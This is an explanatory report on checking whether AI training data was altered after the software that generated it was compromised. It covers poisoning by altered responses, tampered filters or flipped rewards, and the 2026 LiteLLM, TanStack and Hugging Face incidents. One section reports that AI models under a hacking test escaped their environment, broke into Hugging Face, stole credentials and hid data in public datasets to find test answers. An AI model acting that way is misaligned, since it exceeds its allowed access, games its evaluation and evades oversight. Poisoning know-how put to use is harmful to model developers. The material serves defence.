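# Verifying training data after the software that generated it was compromised

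## What is data-generation tooling, and what does it mean for its output to be intact?

Data-generation tooling is the software that produces training data for AI models. It composes prompts, sends them to a language model, collects the answers, discards the ones that fail its checks and stores the rest. The model that writes the answers is called the teacher model, and the model later trained on them is called the student model. An item in the dataset, such as a question with its answer, is called a sample.

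Much of this tooling consists of packages that outside developers wrote and the team downloaded. A supply-chain compromise attacks its victims through software they already trust and install. When a package turns out to have been malicious, the team has to work out which samples it could have changed, whether it did change any, and whether a student model trained on them is still fit to use.

Data-generation tooling can produce trillions of tokens of text for a single model (a token is a word or a fragment of one). *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for which the supplier DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of those came from rewriting web pages, for example by turning an article into questions and answers. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion.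 The report does not give the synthetic share of that mix, but it would be roughly 40% if all the synthetic text went in. Outsiders often cannot work out this share. For example, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports synthetic web text and filtered real web pages as a single component, which supplied about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of training.

Developers rely even more on synthetic data in the later stages of training, where a model learns to follow instructions and reason. According to NVIDIA's most recent report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, uses mostly synthetic data. Its reasoning data came from models by three other developers: Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming. In *It's All Training* (2026),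 the company PleIAs and its academic partners trained a family of small models entirely on synthetic text that they generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

### One sample, from seed to storage

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail several pipelines from NVIDIA's open-source Data Designer. One generates data for training models to write SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A finished sample pairs a request such as "List paid invoices" with the one-line query that answers it.

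A sample begins as a seed, the input that makes it different from other samples. In the SQL pipeline, the seed is an industry, a topic, a difficulty level and a writing style, which software picks at random from prepared lists. In other pipelines, the seed may be a document, a snippet of code or an existing question. The software then makes a prompt by inserting the seed into the blanks in a text template.

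The prompt usually reaches the teacher model through a gateway, which is software that passes requests to model providers and returns their responses. A gateway saves the team from writing separate code for each provider. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents another open-source generation library, which reaches more than 100 providers through a single gateway package called LiteLLM. Every prompt and answer passes through the gateway, as do the keys that authorise the requests.

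The teacher writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This random choice is called sampling, a separate meaning from "sample" as an item of data. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. An example configuration in CuratorKIT sets it to 0.7 for the model that generates answers and 0.1 for the model that grades them. At 0.7, the same prompt will often produce different wording each time.

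The teacher model returns raw text, often with its reasoning or some formatting around the useful part. A parser extracts the pieces that the pipeline needs. In the SQL pipeline, this happens several times for a single sample, because the teacher first writes the request, then an imaginary database for the request to refer to, and then the query. Each piece goes into a later prompt, so a change to an early piece affects everything generated after it.

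Filters and graders then determine whether the sample stays. A filter can be a fixed rule, such as a check that the query is valid in the chosen SQL dialect. A grader is often another language model with a scoring guide, and the SQL pipeline uses five of them. These stages shape the dataset at least as much as the teacher does. The pipeline kept 96,500 of 300,000 candidates, discarding about 68% of what the teacher wrote.

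Deduplication removes repeated samples. CuratorKIT first drops samples whose text is identical after normalisation, then looks for near-copies by comparing short runs of characters, with a default similarity threshold of 0.85. Whether a sample is kept can therefore depend on which samples the pipeline has already accepted. Finally, storage code writes the remaining samples to disk and converts them to the format the training program expects, typically a conversation between a user and an assistant.

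Human-written data also passes through software. People type answers, or choose the better of two responses, in an annotation platform such as Label Studio. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how further software then filters, deduplicates and splits the results. A malicious package anywhere between the annotator's screen and the disk can alter a human's answer as easily as a machine's.

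Software also generates training data for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, or reward, for each attempt. The tasks, tools and scoring program together make up an environment. For one environment in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a teacher model wrote analyst-style questions from the filings of S&P 500 companies, and software used repeated voting to check that the questions had answers. In a programming environment from the same report, software compiles the model's code, runs it against tests and awards 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. This reward is also training data, and the software that produces it relies on multiple packages.

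### Packages, registries and pins

A dependency is a software package that a program relies on. The team picks its direct dependencies, and the packages that those require are called transitive dependencies. For example, CuratorKIT relies on LiteLLM to reach models, Microsoft's Presidio to find personal information and Faker to generate replacements for it, and each of these has dependencies of its own. Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects that cover an AI system from data collection to deployment. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The whole stack contains about 392 million lines of code, which is more than any team reads before starting a generation run.

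Packages come from a package registry, a server such as the Python Package Index where developers upload releases and installers fetch them by name. Many projects use an automated build and release pipeline, a set of scripts that tests the code after each change, bundles it into a release and uploads it to the registry. The pipeline needs permission to publish, so anyone who controls it can put out a malicious release under the package's real name, as attackers did with LiteLLM in early 2026.

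By default, an installer generally selects the newest release that satisfies the program's requirements. A pinned version is an instruction to install one exact release, such as 1.4.2. Pinning keeps out malicious releases published after the team chose its version. It does not protect a team that pinned a malicious release, and it can keep that release installed after other users have replaced it.

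A version number is also only a label, and a hash gives a firmer check. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. If the team records each package's hash next to its version number, the installer can reject any file whose hash does not match. The publisher can also use a secret key to compute a digital signature for the file. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file.

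Both checks establish that a file is the one the publisher released, but not that the release was safe. If an attacker has taken over the publisher's release pipeline, a malicious package can have a correct hash and a valid signature.

### Integrity, confidentiality and quality

Information security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies them to AI systems. It defines integrity as ensuring that data and systems "remain authentic and uncorrupted throughout their lifecycle". For AI, this means that nobody has tampered with the model, its training data or the infrastructure around them.

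The word "remain" fits generated data poorly because a sample may never have had a clean original. Malicious code in the gateway can alter it before it first reaches the disk. CuratorKIT, for example, writes a list of hashes of its output files at the end of every run. A team can later use the list to confirm that nobody has edited the files since, but the hashes would still match if the gateway had rewritten some of the answers during the run.

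For generated data, integrity has to be defined in terms of the process. A dataset is intact if it is what the intended process would have produced. That process consists of the team's own seeds, templates, teacher model, settings and filters, running on untampered software. An altered sample is one that differs from what the untampered tooling would have produced or kept. This includes a sample that a tampered filter let through and a clean filter would have rejected, even if its text is unchanged. A tampered filter can also remove good samples, and a dataset missing them is not intact either.

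Because generation involves randomness, the teacher could have given many different answers to the same prompt, each with its own probability. Outside services add further variation, and Greco and colleagues write that reproducibility "is not perfect determinism" because model endpoints, provider settings and external tools may all change. An intact sample is therefore one that the intended process produced without interference. Reading a sample will not always reveal whether it is intact, because an attacker may insert a sentence that the teacher could have written.

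Integrity is different from confidentiality, which concerns who saw the data. A malicious gateway could copy every prompt and key that passes through it and still return each answer unchanged. The team would have suffered a serious breach, but its dataset would be intact. The malicious LiteLLM release at least breached confidentiality, since Cesarano and Monperrus report that it stole cloud credentials and other secrets. Stolen credentials can also lead to an integrity problem later, if the thief uses them to get into the team's data storage.

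Quality, meaning how good the data are, is separate from integrity. When NVIDIA generated Indian-language text for Nemotron 3.5, the same model translated the documents and scored the translations from 0 to 100 for twelve of the languages, and the pipeline kept those that scored at least 75. The report acknowledges that a model judging its own work may favour it. If some poor translations got through for that reason, they are bad data but still intact, because the pipeline ran as designed. The opposite case is more worrying for an investigator, because an altered sample can be fluent, well formatted and even correct, and can pass every filter. High quality scores are therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a dataset.

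### A worked example

Suppose a team generates 1,000,000 samples at an even rate over ten days, or about 4,167 an hour, and later learns that its gateway package was malicious for six of those hours. Those six hours are the exposure window, the period in which the malicious code, or credentials it stole, could have affected the data. The team generated 25,000 samples in that time, or 2.5% of the dataset. If its records show which samples these were, they form the suspect set, meaning all the samples that could have been affected.

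Suppose also that the malicious code altered 250 of the samples in the window, which is 1% of them and one in 4,000 of the whole dataset. The team does not know this number, but choosing it here lets us work out what each verification method would have found.

The team needs to establish exposure, alteration and effect, and each requires different evidence. Exposure is the set of samples the malicious package could have reached, which is 25,000 in the example. The team can determine this from installation records and logs, which show what ran on which machine and when. Alteration is the set of samples the package actually changed, which is 250 in the example. Logs may not be enough to identify these, so the team needs something to compare the samples with, such as a copy of the teacher's responses that never passed through the gateway. Effect is whether the student model behaves differently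 because those 250 samples were in its training data. To find out, the team has to examine the student itself or compare it with one trained without the suspect samples.

If the package could not have reached any samples, it altered none, and the student cannot have learned anything from it. Passing tests does not show that the student's training samples were intact, because a model can train on altered samples and still pass every test the team thinks to run. Exposure does not prove alteration either, since a package that only stole credentials could leave the team with 25,000 suspect samples, none of them altered.

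Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves, and defenders worry about it most. Data can also be altered without that aim. Clumsy malware that cut 250 answers short would have damaged the dataset's integrity without poisoning it. The team could not tell poisoning from this kind of damage by looking at a file's hash or an installation date.

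## How can a tampered dependency change the data a pipeline produces?

A malicious package can change far more of a dataset than its own job requires, because every package a program imports runs in the same process and shares the program's memory and permissions. A package meant only to generate replacement names can therefore read the prompts and answers in memory, open any file the program can open, and use the program's keys for the model provider and data storage. It can also replace another package's functions while the program runs, so a grader may produce tampered verdicts even if its code on disk is unaltered.

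A sandbox limits what code may do, but it usually applies the same limits to the whole process. *Threadbox* (2025), which presents a finer-grained sandbox, points out that a process-wide one forces developers either to give all the code every permission that any part needs or to split the program up. In a generation pipeline, the gateway needs the network and the storage code needs to write to disk, so the package that makes up names gets both permissions. *GoLeash* (2025), a tool for Go programs, also starts from the problem that application-wide sandboxes cannot restrict a single compromised library.

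Running the gateway as a separate process stops it from reading the grader's memory, but it still handles every prompt and answer. If the graders are language models called through the same gateway, it handles their verdicts too.

A package can even run code in programs that never use it. Each time Python starts, it runs any code it finds in certain startup files among the installed packages, according to the Python documentation's *site* page. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how one of the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 used this method. A generation script that never called LiteLLM would still have run the malicious code if the two shared a Python installation. An investigator therefore needs to know where the package was installed, as well as which programs called it.

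Python's developers have begun to narrow this route. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) proposed replacing free-form startup code with a separate type of file that names a function to call, which is easier to audit. Python's Steering Council accepted the proposal in the *PEP 829* discussion thread, and the change arrived in Python 3.15. The Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15* (2026) lists the release date as 9 October 2026. Python will not ignore code in the old files until version 3.18. The new files also run every time Python starts, and Warsaw acknowledges that a malicious package can still use them.

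### Seven points of alteration

The table lists the points at which a tampered package could alter a sample, and what a team might find afterwards.

| Point | What changes | What stays normal | Trace that might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The prompt or instructions that reach the teacher | The template on disk, and the fluency and format of the answers | Token counts, cache use or bills that do not fit the intended prompts |
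| Choice of model | Which model answers | The model name in the response, which the gateway can fill in | The provider's billing by model; lower accuracy on hard questions |
| Response | The answer, after the teacher has written it | The request, the teacher and the provider's bill | A mismatch with a copy that never passed through the gateway |
| Sampling settings or random seed | How varied the answers are, or which possible answer the pipeline gets | The prompt and the teacher; each answer is one the teacher really gave | Unusual repetition across many samples; more calls than the pipeline should need |
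| Filter or grader | Which samples stay | The text of every sample | A shift in the mix of topics or the acceptance rate; rejected samples that a clean filter would keep |
| Label or reward | The score, category or preferred answer | The prompt and the answers | A different result when the team scores the sample again; the annotator's original entry |
| Stored file | Samples that the pipeline had already finished | All records from the generation run | A hash that no longer matches; storage access logs; a difference from a backup |

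A trace is only useful if the malicious code could not edit it. A gateway's own log is weak evidence about that gateway, because the code that altered an answer could also have logged the altered version. The provider's billing records are stronger evidence, since a package on the team's machines cannot normally change them.

### Changes to the request

Gateways routinely rewrite requests because providers expect different formats, so an unwanted change can look like ordinary translation. *VeriRouter* (2026), which proposes a way for clients to verify routing, assumes that a malicious router may interfere with the request, the choice of model or the response. The operator may want to cut costs or insert sponsored content rather than poison the data.

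An added instruction makes the request longer, which may show up in the token count. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays, which are outside services that resell access to models and sit in the same position as a gateway. For one question to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the official service reported 36 input tokens, while two relays reported 4,416. Hidden instructions could explain the difference, but so could altered accounting, because the relay reports the count itself. In the second round of tests, another relay reported a similar surplus, but its Astra answers were about as accurate as the official ones, so a check on answer quality would have found nothing unusual.

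A team that pays the model provider directly can compare the provider's own token count with the number of tokens in the prompts the team meant to send. This would reveal thousands of extra tokens, but probably not a sentence the attacker had replaced with another of the same length.

An accident at LiteLLM in July 2026 shows how long a rewritten request can go unnoticed. In *Incident Report*, Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) trace it to a change in how LiteLLM's gateway handled system messages, which carry instructions from the application rather than from the user. Some customers were running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through LiteLLM and one of the two interfaces of Amazon's Bedrock model service. Claude Code had begun placing system messages in the middle of conversations, and older models rejected these requests. One customer worked around the error by moving every system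 message to the top of the request. LiteLLM adopted this fix in version 1.91.0, released on 4 July.

The fix removed the errors but broke prompt caching. When a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its work on that text and charge a tenth of the normal price. Claude Code added a new system message about every three turns, and moving it to the top changed the beginning of the request, so the provider had to process the whole conversation again. Storing text in the cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal price, so each affected token cost at least 12.5 times as much as it would have from the cache.

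Throughout this time, requests succeeded and the completions were correct. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of text that came from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose two to three times. A customer noticed the problem on 6 July and reported it on 8 July. LiteLLM released a fix on 10 July in version 1.91.2; the fault had been in versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1. LiteLLM had tested the original change only with single-turn requests, which have no earlier conversation to reuse, and neither the human reviewer nor the AI review tools spotted the problem. None of its automated tests or monitoring measured cache use.

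Another fault in the same gateway was easier to notice. In February 2026, an update added an empty setting to certain requests for vLLM, a program that serves models. vLLM rejected all of them, and the incident lasted about three hours (LiteLLM, 2026). The July fault lasted six days because the receiving service accepted the rewritten requests.

The July incident shows that a gateway can rewrite requests without causing an error, although it was not an attack. Wang and colleagues report no effect on correctness, but they do not compare answers from before and after the change. A model that receives its instructions in a different place may word a correct answer differently, which matters for generated data. A pipeline that sends short, separate prompts might not even have had the higher bill as a clue, because it would have had no long conversation in the cache.

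### Changes to the model, its answers and its settings

A gateway can also send the request to a different model and return the name of the one the team requested. Wu and colleagues tested how easily a customer could detect this. They chose questions that the requested model answers correctly and cheaper models often miss, then simulated gateways that replaced some of the requested model's answers with a cheaper model's. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers in place of GPT-6 Astra, the test flagged the substitution in all 1,000 simulations. When the substitute was Luna, a model closer to Astra, the test flagged it in only 4% of simulations where Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, and in 77.7% where it supplied half. These figures are optimistic because the researchers had chosen the questions using answers from the same substitutes.

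If a tampered dependency substitutes a different teacher model, the student could acquire traits that the intended teacher would not have passed on, even when the text looks the same. *Subliminal Learning* describes experiments in which researchers gave teacher models a favourite animal and had them generate sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers picked up the preference, but generally only if teacher and student shared the same base model.

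In August 2026, a researcher showed that a hijacked gateway can rewrite responses after the model has produced them. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the gateway ends the client's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, so it can read and change everything in between. The paper also cites an earlier study that found ways around each of the several client-side defences it tested, including anomaly screening and response logging. A client-side log records only the responses that arrive, which have already been changed.

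Researchers have also found altered responses in commercial services. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who examined 428 routers and found that nine inserted malicious tool calls. (A tool call is a model's request for the user's software to carry out an action.) Two of the routers adapted their behaviour to avoid detection. However, Wu and colleagues confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses from the relays they studied.

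These results are compatible. Wu and colleagues sent ordinary coding and setup questions and screened the answers for harmful packages, commands and destinations. A router that acts only in longer conversations, or when credentials are present, would have passed this screening. So would one that changed a fact or the tone of an answer, which may matter more in training data than a malicious command. Their result is also consistent with a low rate of injection. Under simplifying assumptions, they put the upper limit for confirmed cases at 0.09%, or about 22 of the 25,000 suspect samples in the worked example.

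Changes to the sampling settings are subtler still. Lowering the temperature makes the dataset more repetitive while each answer remains plausible. An attacker could also change the random seed, which is the number from which a program derives its random choices, not the seed that a sample begins with. In the SQL pipeline, for example, a tampered random number generator could make some topics rare. Malicious code could even request several answers to one prompt and return the one that suits the attacker. The extra calls would appear on the provider's bill, but pipelines also make extra calls when they retry after errors.

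The configuration file does not prove which settings took effect. Wu and colleagues found this even with the official services. When they asked Claude Opus 5 to answer without its reasoning step, the service accepted the request but returned 182 tokens of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra rejected a similar setting with an error. A mismatch between the configured settings and the output can therefore occur without tampering.

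### Alteration by selection

A tampered filter can change the dataset as a whole just by choosing which samples to keep, without writing any of its own. The SQL pipeline discarded most of its candidates, so an attacker who controlled its filter would have many to choose from. Every sample kept would still be a genuine answer from the intended teacher.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this with preference data, in which each item pairs a better answer with a worse one. The researchers used a small language model to select 25,000 pairs (about 3.4%) from an existing collection of 740,000 to encourage sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. They made another selection to encourage malicious behaviour. In both cases, training on the selected pairs strengthened the trait more than training on a random subset did, and the effect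 carried over to different student models.

Spot checks are a poor defence against this kind of alteration because it changes which pairs are in the dataset. A reviewer could read many of the 25,000 pairs without finding one that looked wrong. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the paper the selection method comes from, discusses evidence that datasets can transmit signals that individual data points do not reveal.

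A tampered filter can also do damage by removing samples. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of a participant in a legal AI project who withholds every document about a particular statute. The model would then probably handle questions about that statute badly, even though it had learned nothing false. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that researchers have paid little attention to poisoning by deletion, and notes that ordinary curation works in much the same way when it removes harmful or unhelpful samples. A team therefore can't tell whether a gap in the data came from tampering or curation unless it knows what its own rules should have removed.

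The samples a pipeline rejected are often the best evidence of tampering. If the pipeline in the worked example kept about 32% of its candidates, as the SQL pipeline did, it would have generated about 78,000 candidates to produce 25,000 samples during the six hours. A tampered filter could have dropped 250 good samples and let through 250 bad ones without changing the total or the acceptance rate. Running a clean filter over the 25,000 stored samples would find the 250 bad ones, but the team could find the 250 missing ones only if it had saved the rejects. If the attacker had instead chosen among acceptable samples, the clean filter would approve everything in the dataset, and the only evidence would be in the rejects.

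This comparison works well for fixed rules, such as a check that a query is valid. It works less well when the grader is a language model, because even a clean grader may give different verdicts from one run to the next.

Attackers can manipulate data selection without compromising any package. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) considers a data supplier who adapts its material to what a selector favours, and warns that a selector that is better at finding useful data is not automatically safer. So if an untampered filter accepts a suspicious sample, the filter may have worked as designed, and the supplier may be at fault.

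### Changes to labels, rewards and stored files

A tampered dependency can corrupt training data by changing only a label or reward, which can be very small compared with the text it describes. In preference data, switching which answer is marked as better trains the model to prefer the worse one, even though both texts stay the same. Where the reward is a 1 or a 0, a tampered scoring program could reward code that fails its tests by changing one digit. Filters that check language or formatting would not detect either change.

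These changes can be easy to confirm if the team has kept the right records. It can rerun saved code against the original tests on a clean machine and compare the new reward with the old one. For human labels, it can compare the exported dataset with the entries in the annotation platform, provided the malicious code could not change those too. Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the training program uses each reward soon after the model's attempt. If nobody saved the attempts and their rewards, the team cannot recheck rewards that have already affected the model.

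If an attacker changes a file after it is stored, a clean version once existed, so a backup or an earlier hash can reveal the change. The storage service's access log may show when the change happened and which account made it. An attacker can also reach stored files after the malicious package is gone.

### Later changes with stolen credentials

Removing the package does not necessarily end the exposure window. According to HiddenLayer, the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 stole credentials and installed a backdoor that stayed on the machine. LiteLLM reports that its compromised October release also stole credentials. The window stays open until the team has removed any such backdoor and replaced every credential the code could have read.

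Malicious code running inside the pipeline can interfere at any of the seven points, but it can alter a new sample only while the pipeline is producing it. A thief can reach only what the stolen credentials open, though this may include data from long before the compromise. A key with write access to the data storage exposes every file there, and a login for the annotation platform may expose the labels. An ordinary key for the model provider is less dangerous to the data, since it lets the thief send requests at the team's expense but generally not change the answers to the team's own requests. Credentials for the team's code are more serious, because the thief could use them to put malicious code back into the pipeline.

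In the worked example, the exposure window was six hours because no credential was stolen. Suppose the package had also stolen a key with permission to change the stored dataset, and the team had replaced the key three days after the run ended. All 1,000,000 samples would then be suspect, including the 975,000 generated while the gateway was clean.

Hashes can reduce that number again. If the pipeline recorded a hash of each file as it wrote it, and kept the list somewhere the stolen key gave no access to, matching hashes would show that the 975,000 had not changed since. A list in the same storage as the data would be much weaker evidence, because a thief could replace both. The other 25,000 would still be suspect even with a well-protected list, because they passed through the malicious gateway before they were hashed.

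## What did the compromises of 2026 expose, and what did the victims establish?

Attackers reached AI companies and their suppliers several times in 2026 through software those companies trusted. In March and October they published malicious releases of LiteLLM, the gateway package. In May they published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications, and the malware reached two computers at OpenAI. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, through the software that processes its datasets.

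The malicious packages stole credentials. LiteLLM, OpenAI and Hugging Face have not reported any tampering with training data, but they describe their checks on published software in much more detail than any checks on data.

### LiteLLM in March

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious releases of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM said it believed the attack originated with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its automated build pipeline, though its investigation was still open. It believed that a wider compromise of Trivy had given the attackers credentials, which they used to upload the packages directly, bypassing LiteLLM's official release process. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, cites a report by the index's security team that reaches the same conclusion.

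The index quarantined both releases about 40 minutes after they appeared at 10:39 UTC, but LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 UTC, and the scripts it offered for searching build logs covered 08:00 to 12:44. LiteLLM gives no reason for the differences. A wide search is sensible because a team may install packages from its own cached copy of the index, which can keep a release after the index has removed it. These times also cover only when someone could have installed the package, and a gateway that installed it at 10:45 and ran for two more days would have been compromised throughout.

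Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway server, so the code ran inside the program that handles prompts and answers. Version 1.82.8 had the same code plus the startup file described earlier, which ran with every Python program on the machine. The code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and the keys used to log in to other machines, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling one of LiteLLM's. HiddenLayer found that the attackers had hidden the code behind two layers of encoding, so someone skimming the package's text would not have recognised it. LiteLLM describes a credential stealer and mentions no changes to requests or responses, although the code could have made them.

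LiteLLM identified fairly precisely which installations were at risk. Its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and everything it needs, was safe because it pinned its dependencies. LiteLLM's hosted service and copies installed from the source code were also safe. But a team could have received the malicious release without choosing LiteLLM, if another package pulled it in as an unpinned transitive dependency. LiteLLM also reported that nobody had pushed malicious code to its main code base, and it declared its older releases clean after an audit. These findings cover only LiteLLM's software. LiteLLM could not check the prompts and answers that had passed through its users' gateways, because those users ran the gateways on their own machines.

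One of those users was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. An extortion group claimed to have stolen Mercor's data, and Meta paused its work with the company. Neither the claim nor the pause is good evidence of how much data left Mercor, because a group demanding money has a reason to exaggerate, and a customer may stop work as a precaution before anyone knows what happened.

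Both also concern confidentiality. A buyer worried about integrity would need to know whether the thief could write to the stored data as well as read it, and whether Mercor's tooling produced any samples while the malicious release was running. The answers would be in Mercor's installation records and storage logs, which its customers do not hold. A developer that buys data has to rely on the supplier's account of a compromise, unlike one that runs its own pipeline and can check for itself.

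### TanStack in May

In May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages through the project's own trusted release pipeline. The attack was part of a larger campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM, the security company Aikido discovered it on 11 May. The campaign produced malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and of two on the Python Package Index.

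A compromised library for building web pages can endanger a data-generation pipeline that has no obvious use for it, because developers who install the library may have credentials on their computers for the systems that generate and store data.

OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had reached two employees' devices. It did not say how long the malware was active. The attackers got into some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material". The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI decided to replace these as a precaution, and asked all Mac users to update its apps by 12 June.

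OpenAI was still rolling out a setting that makes an installer refuse very new releases, which gives others time to discover malware in them. The two devices did not have the setting yet, and OpenAI believes it would have prevented the download.

OpenAI hired an outside forensic firm and reported some findings more confidently than others. It confirmed that nothing except the limited credentials had left the repositories. It checked its published software and found no unauthorised changes. It also searched the record of apps that Apple had cleared under the old certificates for any that OpenAI had not made. For user data, production systems and intellectual property, it reported only that it had found no evidence of compromise. In the questions and answers below the main statement, OpenAI answers "No" when asked whether anyone compromised its products or user data, then repeats that it found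 no evidence of this.

The statement does not mention training data, which may or may not count as intellectual property here. It also does not identify the repositories, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of them held data-generation code.

The same campaign came closer to data generation with a malicious release, 2.4.6, of mistralai, the Python package for calling Mistral AI's models. A pipeline that uses a Mistral model as its teacher may well import the package, and importing it ran the malware. LiteLLM can also send requests to Mistral, but it ruled out any effect on its own software because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never imports the package. This is stronger evidence than a search that found nothing, because code that never runs cannot alter anything. The finding does not cover other programs on the same machine, and LiteLLM told users who had installed mistralai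 2.4.6 for their own code to follow Mistral's guidance immediately.

### Hugging Face in July

The July intrusion began with a malicious dataset rather than a malicious package. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the dataset exploited two flaws in the platform's dataset-processing software to run code on one of the company's machines. The other cases raise the opposite worry, that compromised tooling could alter the data.

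OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that two of its AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse requests for the test. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied it with software packages, then looked for the test answers on Hugging Face.

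The campaign lasted about four and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems, from 11 July until the company cut off their access on 13 July. They stole credentials, got into several of the machine clusters that run Hugging Face's services, and read an internal database. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one item containing 136 keys. They also obtained permission to change some of the company's source code.

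On 16 July, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces, which are small apps that its users host there. It used a stronger phrase, "verified clean", for the packages and container images that it publishes. (A Docker image is one kind of container image.)

A much longer report, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by a technology company, sets out what Hugging Face checked:

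- **Packages and container images.** Their hashes matched the expected ones.
- **Source code.** Hugging Face reviewed its repositories and found no unauthorised commits (recorded changes to files), branches or changes to automated workflows. The agents had opened a proposed change to test how the build pipeline would react.
- **The internal database.** The agents read it but never wrote to it, and records of network traffic ruled out bulk copying.
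- **Public datasets.** The summary lists them as unaffected but does not describe how Hugging Face checked them.

The first two checks are stronger together because matching hashes would not reveal a change that the agents had made to the source code before the build, a possibility that the review of the repositories addresses. The summary leaves out that the database finding covers only the machines Hugging Face examined. It found no writes from those machines, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

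Hugging Face found no tampering with public datasets, but the agents used public datasets on the platform to store and exchange hidden data, which they placed in commits and branches. noze does not identify the owners of these datasets. If the agents created them, this is consistent with Hugging Face's finding, which presumably concerns datasets that belonged to other people.

The investigators had to reproduce the agents' encoding to find most of the stolen credentials. The agents had disguised their traffic, and a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter as many. The investigators also needed AI to get through more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commercial models blocked this work because the requests contained real attack code, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines.

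Hugging Face changed its account as it learned more. Its first disclosure described two ways of running code. According to noze's summary, the later version said that one of the two flaws only let the agents read files. Hugging Face had also written that five customer datasets the agents had accessed held test answers. On 30 July it changed this to say that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the test.

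Hugging Face disclosed more than OpenAI did, a contrast Forlini (2026) drew in her headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI had asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models behaved, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* found no published results by 16 August. The findings about datasets and packages therefore came from the victim's own investigation, which outside specialists supported.

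### LiteLLM in October

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger security gates. On 21 October, the new process built, signed and published a malicious release, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company soon removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but nobody revoked it. The tool held an access token for the account that owned all of LiteLLM's repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to take that token, which gave control over every repository.

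The attacker then stole similar tokens from two engineers and redirected the release process to a malicious copy of the package, using one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. Normally, approval required a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier in the week to publish more often. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway, and probably used two engineers' tokens to attract less attention.

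The malicious package was on the Python Package Index from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to PyTorchKR. The Docker images stayed up longer, from 11:46 to 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry. LiteLLM's official image had been safe in March, but this time the malicious images carried labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" as well as the version number. A team that asked for the latest image could therefore have received a malicious one without requesting an upgrade. In the worked example, a gateway that ran the malicious image for only those 2 hours and 34 minutes would have handled about 10,700 samples.

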